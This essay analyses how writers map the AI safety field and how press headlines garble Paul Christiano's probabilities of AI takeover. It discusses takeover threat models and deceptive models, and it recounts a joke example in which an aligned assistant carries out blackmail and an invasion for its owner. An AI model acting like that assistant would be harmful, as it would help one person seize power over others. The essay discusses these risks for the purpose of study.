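The researcher set competence aside, reasoning that most AI research already tries to make systems more capable, so extra effort there adds little. It may even do harm, because a system that can't do much can't threaten humanity. A chess program from the 1990s would be harmless even if it were hostile to people. Someone who only wants to avoid a catastrophe might therefore leave competence off the map, but it has to stay if the goal is for AI to cure diseases. Christiano's three branches fit that more ambitious goal better.

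The researcher gave coping with impacts a short paragraph, placing it under AI policy and governance, calling good policies critical both for survival and for the best outcomes, and saying the topic was mostly outside the post's scope. Readers would know that the branch existed and that the researcher had chosen not to cover it.

The redrawn tree also has a box for "deconfusion research", MIRI's term for making a concept clear enough that people can discuss it without talking nonsense. For example, engineers can't design a test for whether a model is trying to deceive its users until someone explains what "trying" means for a neural network. This kind of research won't make any particular system safer, but the other work depends on it, and Christiano's tree has no obvious place for it.

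The biggest change was to alignment. The researcher followed Critch and Krueger in making it one kind of delegation, with one person and one AI system. Cases with many people or many systems, like the five companies and their aquifer, became other kinds of delegation. Shah commented that on Christiano's tree those cases belong under coping with impacts. The change therefore moved them from a branch that people usually leave to governments to one beside alignment, where a computer scientist is more likely to see them as research.

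The researcher said little about the new box, which covered groups of people and systems, partly because there wasn't much existing work to discuss. Christiano's branch for coping with impacts had the same problem.

### The tree without its top

In *My overview of the AI alignment landscape* (2021), Neel Nanda wrote that the fundamental question of alignment research is what people need to do to make the development of AGI safe. He used "AGI" as a catch-all for very powerful AI. He sorted the possible answers into five approaches: tackling particular ways AI might go wrong, making concrete plans for building safe AGI, doing work that seems useful in many scenarios, clearing up confused concepts, and bringing more people into the field.

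Nanda praised Christiano's breakdown as one of the excellent overviews of the field, but divided the work differently. Amplification and debate, which are at the bottom of Christiano's tree, each get a subheading in Nanda's longer draft, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*. The draft has no headings for competence, coping with impacts, or governance. Nanda kept the specific techniques but dropped the higher levels of the tree that connected them to the goal of making AI go well.

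Some of the missing material reappears under another name in Nanda's draft, which includes "AI caused coordination failures" among its dangers. This overlaps heavily with Critch's worries about many systems acting at once. In the comments on his overview, Nanda said his goal as an alignment researcher was to reduce existential risk from powerful AI in whatever way he could, and he counted shaping the technology to improve cooperation as part of the alignment landscape. A reader replied that it would be clearer to keep "alignment" for work that aligns something with something else.

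"Alignment" covers much more in Nanda's overview than on Christiano's tree. A student who reads in one place that alignment is one of three branches, and in another that alignment research is about how to make AGI safe, may conclude that the other two branches have nothing to do with safety, which neither writer meant.

The table lists this entry as presenting one branch as nearly the whole job, which is harsh in some ways. Nanda wrote for people who already thought alignment mattered and wanted to know what its researchers did, so he didn't have to cover the other branches. He also said that the categories were his own, and guessed that others would find them reasonable but controversial. Christiano had titled his post "AI alignment landscape", so anyone who took the tree for a picture of the alignment field was following the title.

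An introduction to alignment published in 2022 borrowed Nanda's categories but changed the question. The categories were now meant to answer what is needed for AGI "to go well", which is close to the goal at the top of Christiano's tree. The introduction also added AI governance as a sixth approach, apparently because Nanda's five were too narrow an answer.

So readers of the introduction learned a little about governance. The introduction gives about a dozen worked examples under its other headings but none under governance. Its few paragraphs on the subject cover how to avoid arms races and how to get technical solutions into use, and mention that AI could cause mass unemployment or make nuclear war more likely. The description of success at the end has people solving governance well enough that developers implement the technical solutions and havoc becomes very unlikely, which makes governance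 mostly a way to help with paying the alignment tax.

The introduction's paragraphs on governance don't discuss people who use an aligned AI to seize power, although its explanation of amplification describes one. A woman called Hannah trains an assistant, Martin, who starts with the greeting in an email and takes on bigger and bigger jobs, until Hannah can tell him to invade France and leave him to work out the blackmail and the battle plan. She ends up ruling the country. The example is a joke and explains the method well, but Martin is perfectly aligned with Hannah and the French still lose their government.

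### A definition on its own

Researchers who cite Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment usually have a narrower question than how to make AI go well. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), for example, is about how to make a language-using system behave as people want, and describes two ways to divide that problem.

The first approach, which comes from Christiano, is to get a system that intends to do what a person wants, then make it competent. The second is to specify an objective that captures what the person wants, then train the system to pursue it as well as possible. Suppose a newspaper wants a tool that summarises court judgments. On the first approach, its engineers would look for a system that is trying to write the summary a reader needs, then improve its grasp of the law. On the second, they would find a way to score summaries and train the system to get high scores. The paper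 suggests that the second approach might achieve the first, if the objective could capture the idea of trying to help.

This division doesn't cover coping with impacts, and it doesn't need to, because what happens to court reporters once every newspaper has the tool is a separate question from how the tool behaves. The paper also keeps Christiano's main warning, that nobody knows how to define "trying" mathematically for an AI system. It adds that asking the system wouldn't help, because nobody would know whether to trust the answer.

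In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith kept Christiano's de dicto reading of "what H wants". He also distinguished intent alignment from sharing someone's values, and said people sometimes overlook the difference.

Journalists have also overlooked the difference between trying to do what someone wants and wanting the same things. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* describes the 2018 definition as having machines' motives align with those of humans. A good butler tries to give his employer the dinner she wants, but he doesn't have to want it himself. An AI system with an ambitious human's motives might want money and power for itself, which alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

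Even researchers have come to use "intent alignment" in different ways. In 2020, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, defined an agent as intent aligned if the best way of pursuing its behavioural objective, the goal its behaviour appears to serve, is aligned with humans. The writer who redrew the tree liked this version because it fits neatly with the split between inner and outer alignment. But it depends on the goal inferred from a system's behaviour, while Christiano's version depends on what the system is trying to do, so two papers could use the phrase for different properties.

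By 2024, Christiano's vocabulary had spread well beyond the tree. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses "intent alignment", "inner alignment" and "alignment tax". It isn't in the sample because these terms were so common by then that their use alone doesn't show where the writers found them. Alignment is third on the paper's list, and the ninth problem is about who produces AI governance and how.

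The paper also describes a "greater alignment problem". Even if researchers learn to align a system's intentions, the method has to work for very powerful systems, and a huge variety of people have to adopt it. That requires a low alignment tax and AI researchers who understand the risk. Christiano would put much of this under paying or reducing the tax, and it resembles Karnofsky's deployment problem. So the paper keeps much of what the maps put beside the technical problem, but counts it as part of alignment.

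### Governance with safety as a neighbour

Conversely, a governance researcher could use Dafoe's name for the field but drop his sections on technical safety or on the ideal world order.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) focuses on computing power, one small part of Dafoe's technical landscape, and on how governments could use it to govern AI.

The paper takes its definition of AI governance from Hua and Belfield (2021), who define it as the study or practice of the systems that "govern or should govern" AI, including norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions. Three of those nouns also appear in Dafoe's definition, but they are common in writing about government, so the overlap doesn't prove that Hua and Belfield drew on Dafoe.

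Dafoe's definition includes the aim of making AI beneficial. Hua and Belfield's doesn't, so it would also fit a government that wanted to use AI against its own people. Their "should" leaves room for the questions in Dafoe's ideal governance cluster, such as which values a world order ought to serve, but the definition doesn't include them.

Technical safety remains in the paper, which lists harm from misaligned AI among the extreme risks and cites research on the alignment problem. It presents control over computing power as only one tool among several. The others include rules about training data, rules about who may work on a model, and a standard for how models perform on tests, which someone technical would have to write. The writers say openly that they are setting the other parts aside, as the writer of the redrawn tree had done.

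One paper isn't enough to show what governance researchers usually do, but it suggests that the main risk in their writing differs from the one in alignment writing. A reader would learn that technical safety matters, but might not realise that anyone had asked what good governance is for.

### Karnofsky's vocabulary

The two works in Karnofsky's column borrowed only wording from him. Nanda told readers who found "AGI" too vague that his favourite precise definition was Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI, which Karnofsky wrote in 2016. Nanda needed only a definition, so he had no reason to bring in digital people or the risk of careless rivals.

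The 2022 introduction used PASTA, Karnofsky's abbreviation for a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It mistakenly expanded the last two words as "technical achievement", though this hardly changes the meaning. The passage containing the term resembles Karnofsky's own case. It argued that AI of this kind would very likely arrive this century, that its arrival would be among the most important events in history, and that it had a meaningful chance of going catastrophically wrong.

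The introduction used the case for the century's importance and left out the deployment problem. Karnofsky published his essay on the deployment problem in December 2022, too late for Nanda and probably for the introduction. But his September 2021 essay had already described the caution and competition frames, so both could have mentioned the conflict between being careful and being first. Most people explaining why AI matters don't need to go into that conflict.

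Works from 2023 onwards would be a fairer test, because the whole map was available to their writers. The sample has none, so it can't settle whether people who cite Karnofsky tend to leave out the deployment problem.

### Several probabilities and one headline

In a late April 2023 interview on the podcast *Bankless*, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10–20%. He also said the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level might be up to 50-50. On 27 April, he published the post with his fuller set of guesses. He explained in the comments that he wrote it largely to avoid confusion, because some people had misinterpreted a few numbers he had given on a podcast.

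The clarification came before much of the press coverage but didn't prevent the confusion. Six days later, Bove (2023) reported the interview in *Fortune* under the headline *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*. Al-Sibai reported it for Futurism, and TechRadar covered it in *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*

| Article | Figure in the headline | What the headline says may happen |
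|---|---|---|
| Bove | 10–20% | AI takes over, and many or most people die |
| Al-Sibai | 20% | An AI apocalypse |
| TechRadar | 50% | Doom for humanity |

On its own, the last headline makes Christiano seem at least two and a half times as worried as the first does. Bove and Al-Sibai each gave both figures in their articles, so anyone who read past the headline could compare them.

The two figures roughly match the post, where Christiano gave a 46% chance of an irreversibly bad future and an 11% chance that most people die because of a takeover. But more than half of the 46% came from causes other than takeover. A headline that attributes the whole 46% to AI hides the risk that would remain if every system were aligned.

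Although one reader of the post followed the subject closely, they had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. They also asked what to call the 46%, since "AI risk" seemed the wrong name for a number that mostly covered other things.

A widely read online list of such forecasts gives Christiano a single figure of 50%. Its footnote gives about 20% each for takeover and human extinction. But Christiano had given 20% as the chance that most people would die, and he had explained in the comments that "most" meant more than half. The list's main column had room for more than one figure, since it gives two for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

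A single probability of doom doesn't show which outcomes a person fears. The list puts Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, at 12%. According to a reader of Christiano's post, Buterin also gave at least a 9% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2050, which is about three quarters of his 12%. The death of most people makes up at most 20 of Christiano's 46 points, or 43%. Christiano's probability of doom is nearly four times Buterin's, but his probability of mass death is only about twice as large. This comparison is rough, because the two men gave different dates and meant different numbers of deaths.

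Karnofsky's entry on the same list, which gives his probability of doom as 10–90%, is a more serious mistake. He had written that, assuming people build transformative AI very soon, he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. The list presents the range he found reasonable as his own forecast and omits the assumption. By the standard used for medical citations, the source doesn't support the claim.

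### The same problem in 2026

The numbers reached a much larger audience in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew over 110 million views, and describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, including people using AI as a weapon. Of the estimates it quotes, Hinton's 10–20% is the chance that AI causes human extinction, while Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios also points out that inside a company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while most people hear it like the odds of a plane crash.

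Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto that November and then another podcast interview. He offered at least four probabilities in about a week.

| Probability | Event | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | AI takeover | No date given | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| Maybe 20% | Misaligned AI ends normal life, because people are dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage | Within a year | None stated |
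| Closer to 10% than to 1% | AI takeover | Over the next year | None stated, but "significantly more" if developers race without precautions |
| Maybe one third | Somebody builds superintelligence | Within a year | The industry doesn't slow down |

The figures for the coming year may be consistent, because the 20% covers every way misaligned AI could end people's normal lives, while the 10% covers only a takeover. Christiano has also warned that his numbers change from one day to the next.

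*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) opens with the suggestion that a coin toss might be the best odds people could get of avoiding a takeover in the next year or so. This combines the probability in the table's first row with the date in the second and omits the condition. Wilkins quoted both of Christiano's statements correctly a few lines later, so a careful reader could have spotted the difference.

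Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* was closer. Her headline has the right event and date, and her article explains that the risk would be higher if developers raced ahead. But "about 10%" sounds more precise than the original wording, "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk."

Journalists had good reasons for some of this. A headline has room for one number, and Christiano gave several. "Doom" was his own word in the 2023 interview. His 2026 lectures were about AI takeover, so reporters who wrote only about takeover weren't leaving out the other half of his 2023 estimate.

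Dropping the condition on the coin-flip estimate is harder to excuse, because keeping it takes only a few words. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said the estimate applied if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also kept the condition, though he wrote about things ending disastrously rather than about a takeover.

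Readers need the condition because it describes something people can change. Christiano spent part of his lectures explaining what slowing down would involve, from shared safety standards to international coordination. If readers take the coin flip as simply the chance that AI takes over next year, those measures seem irrelevant.
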